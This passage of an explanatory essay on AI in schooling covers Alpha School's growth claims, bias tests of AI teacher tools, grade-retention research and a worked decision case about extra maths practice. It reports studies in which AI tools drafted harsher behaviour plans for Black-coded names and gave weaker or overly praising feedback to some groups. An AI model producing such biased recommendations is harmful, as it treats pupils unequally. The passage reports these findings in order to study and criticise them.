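The expected gain is the median gain for pupils in the same grade with the same starting score. A third grader who reads at the 50th percentile might have an expected gain of 7 points between autumn and winter, so a gain of 14 counts as "2x growth".

The ratio is unreliable when the expected gain is close to zero, as it often is in high school. A ninth grader at the 90th percentile in reading has an expected gain of 0.23 points over the year. If that pupil gains two points, which is within normal random variation, the ratio is about 9. According to an Alpha parent whom Piper cites, the school averages these ratios across pupils. The average for this ninth grader and a third grader who gained exactly the expected 7 points would be about 5. Dividing their total gain by their total expected gain instead gives (2 + 7) / (0.23 + 7), or about 1.2.

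Piper also notes that Alpha offers large prizes for good MAP scores, which may raise effort on test day, though Fryer's result gives some reason to doubt this. She still thinks the school probably produces real gains for children it suits. Many parents she came across knew the marketing was exaggerated and loved the school anyway.

Alpha's internal data, which The New York Times reviewed and Arshad summarises, show that 42% of pupils met the 2x goal in both maths and reading. Among pupils up to eighth grade, about half missed it in maths and about a fifth in reading. These figures cast more doubt on the advertising than on the teaching, because a child who grows 1.5 times as much as the median pupil has missed the goal but is still doing well. The result for weaker pupils is more concerning. Only 37% of those who began the year at or below the national median in maths had met the goal by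 winter, and these are the children for whom a school would most often consider extra practice.

Results from publicly funded schools have fallen well short of Alpha's forecasts. An online charter school in Arizona that uses Alpha's platform had predicted that 65% of pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in maths after a year. The Texas Tribune reports preliminary figures of 28% and 10%. At Texas Preparatory School, a struggling charter school in Austin that adopted the platform, the share of pupils who passed state tests rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. An Alpha leader had told officials that 50% to 60% were passing. Neither school had a comparison group of similar pupils, so the scores don't show that the software did harm.

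No outside researcher has evaluated Alpha's model. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told CNN that Alpha refuses to allow independent research, while Alpha says it has hired learning scientists and other researchers to assess its outcomes. *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller's Newsweek report of November 2026, cites Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education. She says that Alpha may be doing something interesting but that the evidence lags behind the claims. She objects that the figures come from the school itself, cover less than a full year and adjust only for pupils' autumn scores. Families who can pay up to $75,000 a year differ from the average family in many other ways.

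### The case for keeping the model

Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, argues that critics compare the software with a good teacher whom many children never get. He told Scientific American that teaching quality often varies more within a school than between schools, and that "you can't scale good teaching". A company can update software in every classroom at once, and the software can respond to each answer far sooner than a teacher can mark it.

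Research supports part of this. In a 2025 randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course, students who used an AI tutor that their professors had trained had median learning gains more than twice those of students in an active-learning class. These were undergraduates, so the result may not apply to ten-year-olds. A review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils found generally positive effects from AI-driven tutoring, but almost no advantage over tutoring software without AI. Kelly Miller, a co-author of the Harvard study, thinks Alpha's approach is better than most current schooling, but she uses AI to teach the basics so that she can spend class time on harder work with her students. She doubts there is much point in using AI without that relationship between teacher and student.

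Schiffres, who founded a charter network that used similar software, argues that schools can fix the flaws and keep the model. He proposes that schools never use food as a reward, honour special-needs accommodations, have teachers meet pupils often, and protect class time for problems that need explanation. Most of these changes are cheap and would help. They would also restore much of the teaching role that Alpha removed, so the result would be rather different from Alpha's model. Schiffres adds that families can leave a school that fails them. Some families did leave the Brownsville school, but Lopez's daughters had already spent two years there.

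Alpha is expanding while the argument continues. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* reported in August 2026 that Alpha planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 within the school year, and by November Krudy and Miller counted 46 schools. More than 2,600 public-school pupils in Texas and South Carolina also use the platform. Texas rejected Alpha's charter application in 2025, but most Alpha campuses there have since joined the state's voucher program, which pays private-school fees from public money. To qualify, a school must operate in Texas, be accredited, have run for two years and give annual standardised tests, but it doesn't have to show that pupils learn.

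### Behaviour plans that vary with a pupil's name

A recommendation can also be harsher for one child than for another with the same difficulties. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a moderate risk overall. The most worrying results came from tools that draft behaviour plans.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test of two tools, one from MagicSchool and one built on Google's Gemini. Researchers entered the same request about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, changing only the name. They ran it 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they associate with Black people, half of them male and half female. Common Sense Media concluded that the plans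 for Black-coded names were more punitive and less supportive than those for white-coded names.

For "Annie", Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and regular positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, with reinforcement for desired behaviour. Its plan for "Kareem" was to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, and did not mention positive reinforcement. A teacher could defend any of the three plans on its own. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programs, says he thought the individual plans for Black-coded names were pretty good until he compared the two whole sets.

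Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the findings. But Google switched off the shortcut in Google Classroom that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it warns users about bias and tells them to leave out pupils' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media on better bias detection. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because these tools give a different answer each time and companies keep changing the models.

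Human review offers little protection here, because the teacher who approves Lakeesha's plan never sees the one Annie would have got. If the teacher tried a second name once or twice, any differences would mostly be random variation. Repeating the test on a large scale is a job for the vendor or the school district. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans or special-education plans, because these require information from several sources over a long period and the tools have very little information to work from.

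### When a recommendation is too timid

A plan can look mild on all six questions and still fail the child. Some assistants rewrite texts at an easier level by default for struggling readers. This takes no extra time and creates no pressure, and the teacher can stop it any day. But Torney told Prothero that a pupil who reads only easier texts for a whole year won't make progress towards texts at grade level. The pupil's scores may even look healthy, because the questions are easier too. Parents will notice if an overworked child cries or stays up late, but nobody is likely to complain about a child who is comfortable and learning little. Able pupils whom the school hasn't identified can go unchallenged in the same way.

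AI feedback on essays can make this error for some groups of pupils more than others. Education Week (2026) describes a study in which Stanford researchers asked AI for feedback on essays. They first gave no information about the writer, then added randomly assigned descriptions of race, gender, attainment, disability or fluency in English, and finally gave only a name that suggested race or gender. Writers described as students of colour were more likely to be told to "polish" their work. The researchers told Fox News that some feedback for pupils identified by race or disability relied too much on praise and offered less substantive criticism. Feedback for pupils still learning English was often intensely negative. Tanya Baker, director of the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic pupils might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Leaving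 out the name may not prevent this, because learning platforms often already hold data on attainment and language, and AI can sometimes infer other characteristics.

Anyone who turns down an aggressive plan should also ask what will happen to the child without it. In the invented case, the girl's teacher and father may be right to refuse the 40 minutes. But she will need fractions for algebra, and if she really is weak on them, refusing the plan will not by itself make her better prepared. They could instead try ten minutes a day with her teacher and check her work on paper after three weeks.

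## What teachers and parents weigh that the system does not measure

Choosing between 40 minutes of practice a day and 10 means deciding what the other half-hour is worth. The program gives the girl's teacher and father a forecast of the learning gains from practice. To weigh against that, they have only a feeling that she needs time to play. *Educational Goods*, by two philosophers and two social scientists (Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, 2018), lists what people should care about when they make decisions about schools. It is meant for policymakers, but most of the list also applies to a single pupil.

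### What schooling is for

Teachers and parents weigh educational goods, which are the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that children develop for their own benefit and other people's. Brighouse and colleagues' 2020 summary of *Educational Goods* sorts them into six capacities: economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy personal relationships, regarding others as moral equals, and personal fulfilment.

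Childhood goods are the parts of a child's daily life that matter whether or not they build any of those capacities. An afternoon with the children next door counts even if the girl learns nothing from it. The list also covers how educational goods are shared out. Schools may want every child to have enough, all children to have the same, or the children with the worst prospects to get the most help, and these aims can conflict. The list includes parents' interests too, and some values that matter mainly for policy, such as respect for the democratic process.

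The table turns these values into questions about a recommendation. The last two rows come from other sources.

| Value | Question to ask | The girl's 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities for later life | Which capacity does the plan build, and which does it take time from? | She needs fractions for algebra, but she also learns to get on with people by playing next door |
| Goods of childhood | Would the loss matter even if it had no effect on her as an adult? | She loses most of her free time on some days |
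| Fair distribution | Who gets the help, and who goes without? | If her teacher supervises the practice, other pupils get less of his time |
| Parents' interests | What does the plan do to family life? | Practice after supper takes up the time she spends with her father |
| An open future | Which options might close, and could she reopen them? | Weak maths could rule out some courses later, though she can still catch up next year |
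| The child's right to be heard | Has anyone asked her, and could her answer change the plan? | She might accept 15 minutes before school |

Brighouse and colleagues propose four steps for a decision: identify the values at stake, work out which options could serve them, compare the options using evidence, and choose the best overall. When software makes a recommendation, much of this tends to be settled already. Its developers have chosen the value (the test score), and the teacher sees one option instead of several. The teacher can go back to the first step in a few minutes and may find an option the program doesn't offer, such as a different explanation.

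Brighouse and colleagues say they offer no guidance on how much each value in their framework should count. Hand (2020), in *Two Worries about Educational Goods*, objects that the framework leaves out rationality, or responsiveness to reasons, and doubts that parents' interests belong among the independent values. The first objection matters for a maths program because a pupil can reach a mastery threshold without being able to explain why the method works. The second would change how much the father's evenings count. Hand's view seems to imply that the father should argue only from what his daughter would lose, not from his own loss.

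### An open future, and a say in it

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a reason to be especially careful with plans that are hard to reverse. In a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, he argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A ten-year-old can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to do so later by closing off those options now.

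This argument can support either side of the dispute about fractions. A girl who never masters them may be unable to go into engineering at 18, but one who does little besides maths may never discover that she likes music. No upbringing keeps every option open, because time is limited. The argument is most useful for judging whether a decision can be reversed. A pupil can make up ten weeks of missed practice the next year, but she can't easily undo a move to a course that doesn't lead to algebra.

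Some experiences are also harder to postpone than others. In *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*, Nathan Kraai, who directs innovation at a Massachusetts school, expects that pupils who go without chatbots in seventh grade will have plenty of chances to use them later. He is less sure that children can put off working through confusion with another person, or being bored long enough to become curious.

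The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) adds that children who can form a view have a right to express it on matters that affect them, and that adults should give their views weight according to their age and maturity. It also recognises a right to rest and play. The right to be heard doesn't give children the final say, so if the girl wants no maths at all, her father can overrule her after listening.

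Giving children some choice may also help them learn. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* cites an experiment with a learning game in which students with a moderate amount of choice learned more than those with none or a great deal. Letting the girl choose when to practise, or which of two topics to start with, would give her a moderate amount of choice.

### Missing facts, missing outcomes and disagreements

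A program may lack relevant facts about a child, such as that her grandmother died in March or that she sleeps badly because she shares a room with a baby. These facts matter even to someone who cares only about her score on a fractions test, because a tired or grieving child makes errors that reveal little about how well she understands fractions. More data can close this gap. Her father can tell the school, and staff can enter the information if the program has a field for it.

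A program may not record some outcomes, such as whether a pupil has friends or believes she can do maths. Collecting more data only partly closes this gap. A school can ask her every Friday how confident she feels, but her answer on a five-point scale is a proxy for her confidence, just as a quiz score is a proxy for what she has learned.

Finally, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to do. Suppose everyone agrees that the 40 minutes would raise her score by 0.1 SD and halve the time she spends with her friends. One parent might accept that exchange and another might refuse it, and neither would be making a factual mistake. Choosing how much weight the time-allocation model gives to wider development is the same kind of judgement.

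School districts differ in a similar way over chatbots. Kraai reports that New York City has banned student-facing generative AI through eighth grade this school year and Los Angeles has prohibited all student use on district devices. Massachusetts is supporting an AI curriculum for grades 8 to 12. Some of this disagreement is about things nobody knows yet, such as how early use affects writing. But even if districts knew, one might care more about children learning to think unaided and another about preparing them for work with AI.

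Disagreements are easier to handle when people say which kind of objection they are making. If the girl's teacher objects that she has been sleeping badly, he should correct the record and see what the program then recommends. If he objects that she has stopped putting her hand up, he needs evidence that the practice would make this better or worse. If her father simply thinks a ten-year-old should play outside, more data won't settle the matter, and the school has to decide how much say he gets.

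### Teachers who raise scores and teachers who improve behaviour

Leaving outcomes unmeasured would matter little in practice if they reliably improved along with test scores. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) examined whether this holds for teachers' effects on pupils, using records of about 574,000 ninth-graders (aged 14 or 15) in North Carolina. Jackson combined absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade into a "behaviour index", a rough measure of skills such as motivation and self-restraint. Jackson then estimated each teacher's effect on test scores and on the index by comparing pupils' results with those predicted from their earlier records and backgrounds.

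Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour had a correlation of only 0.22. *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, which Jackson wrote for general readers in Education Next, reports that nearly 40% of teachers in the bottom third for improving behaviour were above average at raising test scores. Effects on behaviour also better predicted later outcomes. Having a teacher one standard deviation above average at raising scores increased a pupil's chance of finishing high school on time by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.46 points for a teacher one standard deviation above average at improving behaviour.

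Some of that advantage is built in, because the index includes failing courses and repeating ninth grade, and pupils who do either are less likely to graduate on time. Jackson's 2016 working paper shows that the pattern holds with tenth-grade marks, which a ninth-grade teacher can't inflate, but this addresses lenient marking more than the overlap.

*The Effects of Teacher Quality* avoids the overlap by linking North Carolina's school records to arrest and court records, which provide an outcome further from school. Teachers' effects on test scores were associated with their pupils' college attendance, but not with whether those pupils were later arrested. Teachers who improved school attendance and reduced suspensions made a difference to both college attendance and arrests.

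Neither study shows that raising scores does harm. The correlation of 0.22 is positive, so the teachers who raised scores were also slightly better than average with behaviour. The girl's father could learn little from a better maths score about how she is doing otherwise, but these studies give him no reason to expect that maths practice would make her less motivated.

### Repeating a year

Repeating a year, or grade retention, is one of the largest interventions that a risk score may contribute to, and one of the few whose effects researchers have followed into adult life. They can't measure those effects simply by comparing repeaters with their old classmates, because schools hold back children who were already struggling. But many American states make pupils repeat third grade (age eight or nine) if they fail a reading test, so researchers compare children who just missed the pass mark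 with those who just reached it. The two groups are much alike, except that the first is far more likely to repeat the year.

Chalkbeat's *Holding kids back in 3rd grade can raise test scores* (2026) describes economist Jiee Zhong's study of Texas children who were in third grade in the early 2000s. By the end of fourth grade, those who had repeated third grade had much higher scores than similar pupils who had moved up. Their lead then faded, and they missed more school. They were also nine percentage points less likely to graduate from high school, and at 26 they earned nearly $3,500 (19%) less a year.

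The earnings figure is uncertain. In *Online Appendix for "Early Grade Retention Harms Adult Earnings"*, Zhong estimates an average loss of $3,518 a year between ages 23 and 26, but the standard error implies a range of roughly $600 to $6,400. A similar comparison at the pass mark for maths was too imprecise to confirm the loss or rule it out.

Florida gave pupils who repeated a grade more help, and they fared better. Schools had to offer them a summer reading camp, a teacher with good appraisals and 90 uninterrupted minutes of reading instruction a day. *The Effects of Test-based Retention on Student Outcomes over Time* (Schwerdt, West and Winters, 2015) found that over the first three years repeaters outscored pupils of the same age who had moved up, by 0.31 standard deviations in reading and 0.23 in maths. Those leads disappeared within five years. Repeaters still got better marks in high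 school and took fewer remedial courses. They were just as likely to graduate, though on average about seven and a half months later.

Comparing pupils at the same grade level can make repeating a grade look better than it is. Repeaters take the fourth-grade test a year older than pupils who did not repeat, and after an extra year of school. Compared this way, Florida's repeaters were still ahead in reading in tenth grade. A school that tracks progress against grade-level benchmarks would see this lead but miss that pupils of the same age had caught up.

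Other studies found clearer benefits. Hwang and Koedel's *Helping or Hurting* reports that in Indiana the gains lasted into middle school, with no sign of harm to attendance or discipline. However, it didn't cover self-esteem, friendships, confidence or high school results, as Education Research Report (2023) notes. Figlio and Özek's *An Extra Year to Learn English?* (2019) found that in 12 Florida districts, repeating third grade halved the time English learners took to become proficient and more than tripled their chance of taking high school courses that count towards a college degree.

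Quintero (2025), in *Is grade retention a gateway or gatekeeper for English learners?*, found that pupils learning English in Texas also made large early gains after repeating a grade, scoring 0.94 SD higher in fourth-grade reading and 0.76 SD higher in fifth grade. The study found no significant difference later in graduation, college entry or earnings in their early twenties. Quintero says that Texas law required small classes with extra teaching for repeaters, but Chalkbeat, drawing on Zhong's paper, says that repeaters didn't necessarily get extra help. Both may be right if some schools did only the minimum. In Quintero's study, the effects on graduation were better in schools that spent more on this teaching, although those schools may have differed in other ways.

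Repeating a later year seems to be worse than repeating an earlier one. *The Effect of Grade Retention on High School Completion* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2009) found no effect on whether younger pupils in Chicago finished high school, but those who repeated eighth grade were less likely to finish. *The Effect of Grade Retention on Adult Crime* (Eren, Lovenheim and Mocan, 2022) found that repeating eighth grade in Louisiana raised the chance of a conviction for violent crime by 1.05 percentage points, or 58%. *Long-Term Effects of Grade Retention* (ter Meulen, 2023) compared Dutch pupils who narrowly failed the exit exam of an academic secondary school and repeated the year with those who narrowly passed. Both groups reached the same final level of education, but those who repeated earned 8.5% less at 28 because they had less work experience.

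A study from Michigan casts doubt on the arithmetic behind many of these estimates. Some pupils who fail the test move up anyway, so researchers divide the effect of failing by the increase in the chance of repeating. *The Impacts of Grade Retention Policy With Minimal Retention* reports that when a low score flagged pupils for repeating, their reading improved by 0.045 SD by the next year, while their chance of repeating rose by only 3.4 percentage points. The usual calculation gives

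effect of repeating = 0.045 / 0.034 ≈ 1.3 SD

which is implausibly large. The flag had a similar effect in districts where nobody repeated. Teachers reported giving flagged pupils more intensive reading support, and this support probably produced much of the gain. If the same thing happened in other states, earlier studies may have credited the repeated year with gains that came from extra teaching. Extra teaching could hardly explain the lower earnings in Texas, though.

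Comparing pupils near the pass mark also misses how the threat of repeating a grade affects everyone else. *Can the Prospect of 3rd Grade Retention Improve Early Literacy?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a study suggesting that scores can rise before any child repeats. However, a research note published by FutureEd, a think tank, reports that statewide retention rules generally had no significant effect on fourth-grade scores and helped only alongside broader literacy programs.

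For the Texas pupils near the pass mark, repeating a year was closer to a net harm than to a trade-off, because the higher scores faded and the losses remained. Florida's version does involve a trade-off, since the child would graduate later and spend a year apart from classmates in return for better marks in high school. Families could reasonably accept this or ask for the 90 minutes of reading without the repeated year.

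### Better practice scores and worse exam scores

A measured gain can also be misleading about what it is supposed to measure. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam on very similar problems without notes or a computer. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their books, some also had a chat interface much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor built on the same AI model, GPT-4. Teachers had supplied this tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

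| How pupils practised | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| Chat interface | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

These figures adjust for differences between classes. Pupils with the chat interface scored 48% higher than the books-only group during practice and 17% lower in the exam. The exam loss was about 0.2 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored more than twice as high as the books-only group during practice, but no differently in the exam.

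Pupils who had used the chat interface didn't realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A teacher who asked them whether the AI was helping would therefore have got the wrong answer.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. But Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the loss was pupils using the chat as a crutch, and a more accurate model would be easier to rely on in this way. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure how much pupils remembered weeks later.

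Later studies found similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI on a commercial maths platform reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI later did worse without it and were more likely to give up. According to *AIED's Unfinished Mission*, the loss of persistence occurred mainly among people who had asked for direct solutions, and those who had asked for hints showed no such harm.

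Cases like these do not require a trade-off between attainment and wider development. Pupils using the chat interface learned less maths, and people in Liu's trials also became less persistent. The practice score was a poor measure of learning, which a school can discover with a short paper test. The test is worth giving before anyone debates whether the girl's 40 minutes are worth the lost play, because she may not be learning much in that time.

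### The case for attainment

Someone who favours the extra practice can reply that attainment is part of a child's development. The definition of educational goods lists knowledge and skills first, and Ladd, one of the framework's creators, discusses attainment in a draft chapter, *Achievement as an Educational Good* (2013). A child who reads well can follow her own interests without waiting for an adult. Jackson's working paper cites research showing that teachers who raise test scores also raise their pupils' later earnings and rates of college attendance.

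Failing at school is also unpleasant, because a child who can't follow the lessons has to sit through them every day, often in front of friends who can. Psychologists who follow pupils over several years generally find that attainment and confidence in a subject reinforce each other. If the girl has stopped putting her hand up because she doesn't understand fractions, teaching her fractions may be the best way to help her confidence, and sending her out to play instead wouldn't address the cause.

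Appeals to "the whole child" can also excuse low expectations. A teacher who says that a struggling pupil needs less pressure may be right, or may have decided that the pupil can't do much better. Nobody can check a remark that general. A good objection names something other people could observe, such as that the pupil has stopped putting her hand up in maths but still does so in history, and proposes another way to teach her the maths. Without such a standard, exceptions are likely to go to the parents who argue best. Chalkbeat notes that in some earlier research, children from more advantaged families were more likely to get exemptions from repeating a year.

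The reply is weaker when time is short. If the practice works but takes 40 minutes out of the girl's evening, she learns more maths and plays less. That is a trade-off even if the maths also makes her more confident. There is no trade-off if the practice replaces something of little use to her, such as problems on a skill she has already mastered, or if the same help fits into her ordinary maths lesson.

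### Whether the software could measure the rest

A developer might respond by measuring the missing outcomes and adding them to the program's objective. Schools already record attendance and suspensions, and Jackson's results suggest that these records contain useful information. Pupils and parents could answer short surveys. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* also proposes using records of how pupils work, including when they ask for help, to assess qualities such as self-direction. It mentions "stealth assessment", in which a program assesses pupils through their ordinary activities, without a separate test.

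Measuring more of a child's life quickly becomes intrusive. Recording attendance requires no extra intrusion, but measuring sleep would mean putting a device in a child's bedroom, and measuring friendship would mean keeping records on other children whose parents never agreed to the plan. Under stealth assessment, a child who doesn't know when the program is assessing her can't object, and she may become more guarded if she finds out. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* concedes that software may be unable to tell real competence from carefully disguised copying without more invasive monitoring.

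The measures would also become less reliable if decisions depended on them. Jackson warns against using the behaviour index to hold teachers accountable, because they could improve it by giving higher marks or not reporting misconduct. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2023), in *The Distributional and Long-Term Effects of Grade Inflation*, found that lenient marking had little to do with teachers' effects on these wider skills. That is reassuring for using the index in research, but teachers might mark differently if their pay depended on it.

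One remedy is to use a measure that the person under pressure can't manipulate. Jackson suggests looking at pupils' behaviour the following year, under a different teacher. The Fordham Institute's *Ready or Not?* proposes judging primary and middle schools partly by the marks their pupils get at the next school. Both measures suit a yearly evaluation of a school or a product, but the results arrive far too late for a program that decides what a child does from day to day.

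Software can distort a measure without anyone intending it. A program that adjusts its recommendations to raise a pupil's weekly confidence rating may set easier problems, because children tend to feel confident when they get everything right. The pupil could also learn that choosing the happiest face on the screen ends the questions sooner.

Adding more outcomes would not settle how much each should count. Jackson's index gives a weight of 0.38 to marks, 0.31 to moving up on time, −0.15 to a suspension and −0.21 to absences (on a logarithmic scale). These weights come from a statistical procedure based on how the four measures vary together. A developer who put the index into a program's objective would be treating them as judgements of how much a suspension matters compared with a bad mark, which they were never meant to be.

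A school can use some of these measures without adding them to the program's objective. It could record attendance and run a short survey each term, keep the results out of the program, and ask a teacher to find out why any figure fell sharply. Nobody would have much reason to distort the figures, since no score or reward would depend on them.

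## Weighing one recommendation: a worked case

The girl's teacher and father now have a more definite plan to consider. The program would take 40 minutes a day, five days a week, for the 12 weeks before the summer test, or 40 hours in total. The school would take this time from recess and music instead of her evenings. The predicted gain is 0.10 SD, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.20. All the numbers about the girl, and about two other pupils who appear later, are invented. Whether her father has a legal right to refuse is a separate question, so suppose he and the teacher want to decide together.

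### Step 1: Find out what the prediction means

The teacher should first ask the vendor what the comparison group was doing. If those pupils did no extra maths, part of the gain may come from the added time, and 40 minutes of worksheets might have worked as well. If they spent the same time on worksheets, the gain shows what the software adds.

Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues made the second kind of comparison with about 6,000 Russian third-graders in *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (2022). Some classes did their usual paper homework, some replaced part of it with 20 to 25 minutes of maths software a week, and some used the software for twice as long. Total homework time stayed about the same. The lower dose raised maths scores by about 0.10 SD, and doubling it added nothing. Interest in maths rose clearly only at the lower dose, although the difference between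 the two doses could have been due to chance.

The girl's plan takes 200 minutes a week, at least four times the larger dose in the Russian trial, so that trial can't show what effect her plan would have. Heavy use can help children learn. Bettinger and colleagues cite a gain of 0.59 SD from after-school centres in India that used Mindspark for six 90-minute sessions a week, though those centres also provided teaching and added to the children's learning time.

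The teacher also needs to know which pupils the estimate describes. Khan Academy, an American learning site, reported in 2022 that pupils who used its program as recommended gained 0.26 SD. According to Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, that meant at least 30 minutes a week, and only 4.7% of pupils managed it. The study covered 99 school districts (Korbey, 2025), so one badly run school can't explain the low figure. Pupils who keep to a schedule that few others follow are probably keener or better supported, and some would have made larger gains than their classmates anyway.

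Suppose the vendor replies that the 0.10 is the difference between pupils who completed the plan and pupils who didn't. The teacher might guess that more than half of that difference is due to the kind of pupil who completes such a plan, and estimate the true gain at 0.04. He should also ask whether the range of 0 to 0.20 is for the average gain or for individual pupils' gains.

### Step 2: List what the time displaces and what each person knows

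Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), who study how people set objectives, cite evidence that organisations decide better when they consider more criteria, and that firms often consider too few. One adult's list of what matters for a child may well also be too short. The teacher, the father and the girl could each use the wider goods of childhood and schooling as a prompt to write a list, then compare them.

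Her teacher writes that recess is the only time the girl sees a friend from another class, and that a pupil who misses 12 weeks of music can't easily rejoin the ensemble. Her father writes that she has been sleeping badly. The girl says she gets lost when the denominators differ. The worksheet on which her teacher saw her succeed had only fractions with the same denominator, so the program correctly identified a weakness even though her teacher was right that she could do some fractions.

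Some schools use a formal procedure called conjoint behavioural consultation for this kind of conversation. A consultant, such as a school psychologist, takes a parent and a teacher through four stages, which Global Family Research Project's *Conjoint Behavioral Consultation* lists as identifying needs, analysing them, developing a plan and evaluating it. Sheridan, Garbacz and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomised trial with 207 children whose teachers had identified them as disruptive, and found benefits for parents and for the children at home. The trial was about behaviour, so it doesn't show that the procedure improves decisions about maths practice. Still, a teacher and a parent can go through the same four stages in a short meeting without a psychologist.

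### Step 3: Work out the break-even weight

The adults must now decide how much the loss of recess and music counts against the gain in maths. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much people must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. The adults can't work out this trade-off by asking whether music matters more than maths, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake.

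Suppose the adults imagine a scale for wider development on which children differ as much as they do in test scores, and judge that the plan would cost the girl 0.06 on it. Let G be the gain in maths, L the loss elsewhere, and w the number of units of learning that one unit of the loss is worth. The plan is worth it if

G > w × L, or equivalently w < G / L

The break-even weight is the learning gain divided by the loss, G / L. With a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.06, it is 1.67, so the plan makes sense only for someone who counts a unit of the loss as less than 1.67 units of learning. If the true gain is 0.04, the break-even weight falls to 0.67, and someone who counts a unit of loss and a unit of learning equally should reject the plan.

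| True gain in maths | Break-even weight if the loss is 0.03 | If the loss is 0.06 | If the loss is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis to government agencies that can't quantify some of a rule's benefits. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although under most reasonable assumptions the measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of the costs. The department had to judge whether the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, made up the difference.

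Sunstein also suggests looking at comparable cases where people have already settled on a value. If the girl's father turned down a reading club last year because it clashed with choir, that decision gives a rough idea of how he weighs music against schoolwork.

A single figure for the loss can hide a small chance of serious harm, a danger Farber (2014) raises in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein. The 0.06 might be the average of a 90% chance that the girl loses 0.03 and a 10% chance that she comes to dread school and loses 0.33. Adults who considered only the likelier outcome would calculate a break-even weight of 3.33, twice what it should be.

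### Step 4: Widen the options

Besides accepting or refusing the full plan, the adults have at least two other options.

| Option | Her time | What it displaces | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full plan | 40 hours | Recess and music | Whether the gain is nearer 0.10 or 0.04 |
| Refusal | None | Nothing | Whether she will catch up in ordinary lessons |
| A new explanation from her teacher, ten minutes a day for three weeks | 2.5 hours | Part of her maths lesson, and her teacher's time with other pupils | Whether she is missing an idea or needs practice |
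| A trial of 20 minutes a day for three weeks | 5 hours | Part of recess | Whether three good weeks would lead to 12 |

Since the girl gets lost when the denominators differ, the explanation is probably the best place to start. It doesn't take up any of her recess, and if it works within a week, she may not need the practice. Her teacher could begin the trial at the same time, which might help her more, but then he wouldn't know which had worked.

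If he explains the method again and she still makes many mistakes, the trial has two advantages over the full plan. It is easy to reverse, because she would lose only five hours of recess and keep her place in the ensemble. It may also show something about how she responds to the practice, which would help the adults decide about the rest of the plan.

A simple calculation shows how much that information could be worth. Assume there is an even chance that the practice suits her. If it does, the full plan would gain her 0.20, and if it doesn't, she would gain nothing, so the average gain is still 0.10. Assume too that the adults weigh learning and the loss equally, and that the trial causes an eighth of the full loss of 0.06. She goes on to the full plan only if the trial suggests that the practice suits her.

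| Choice | Net result if the practice suits her | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.040 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial that always gives the right answer | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.063 |
| Trial that is right four times in five | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.043 |

These figures ignore anything she learns during the trial. On these assumptions, a trial has to be right at least about 78% of the time to do as well as going straight to the full plan. If the adults give the loss a weight of 1.67, which leaves them undecided about the full plan, the trial has to be right only about 63% of the time to be worth doing. A trial is therefore most useful to people who are close to undecided.

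### What a three-week trial can detect

The trial can't show whether the girl would gain 0.10 SD. On the MAP test, which Alpha uses, fifth-graders average about 206 points in maths in the autumn and 216 in the spring, according to NWEA's *MAP Growth Norms Technical Manual*. The autumn SD is about 16 points, so a gain of 0.10 SD is about 1.6 points.

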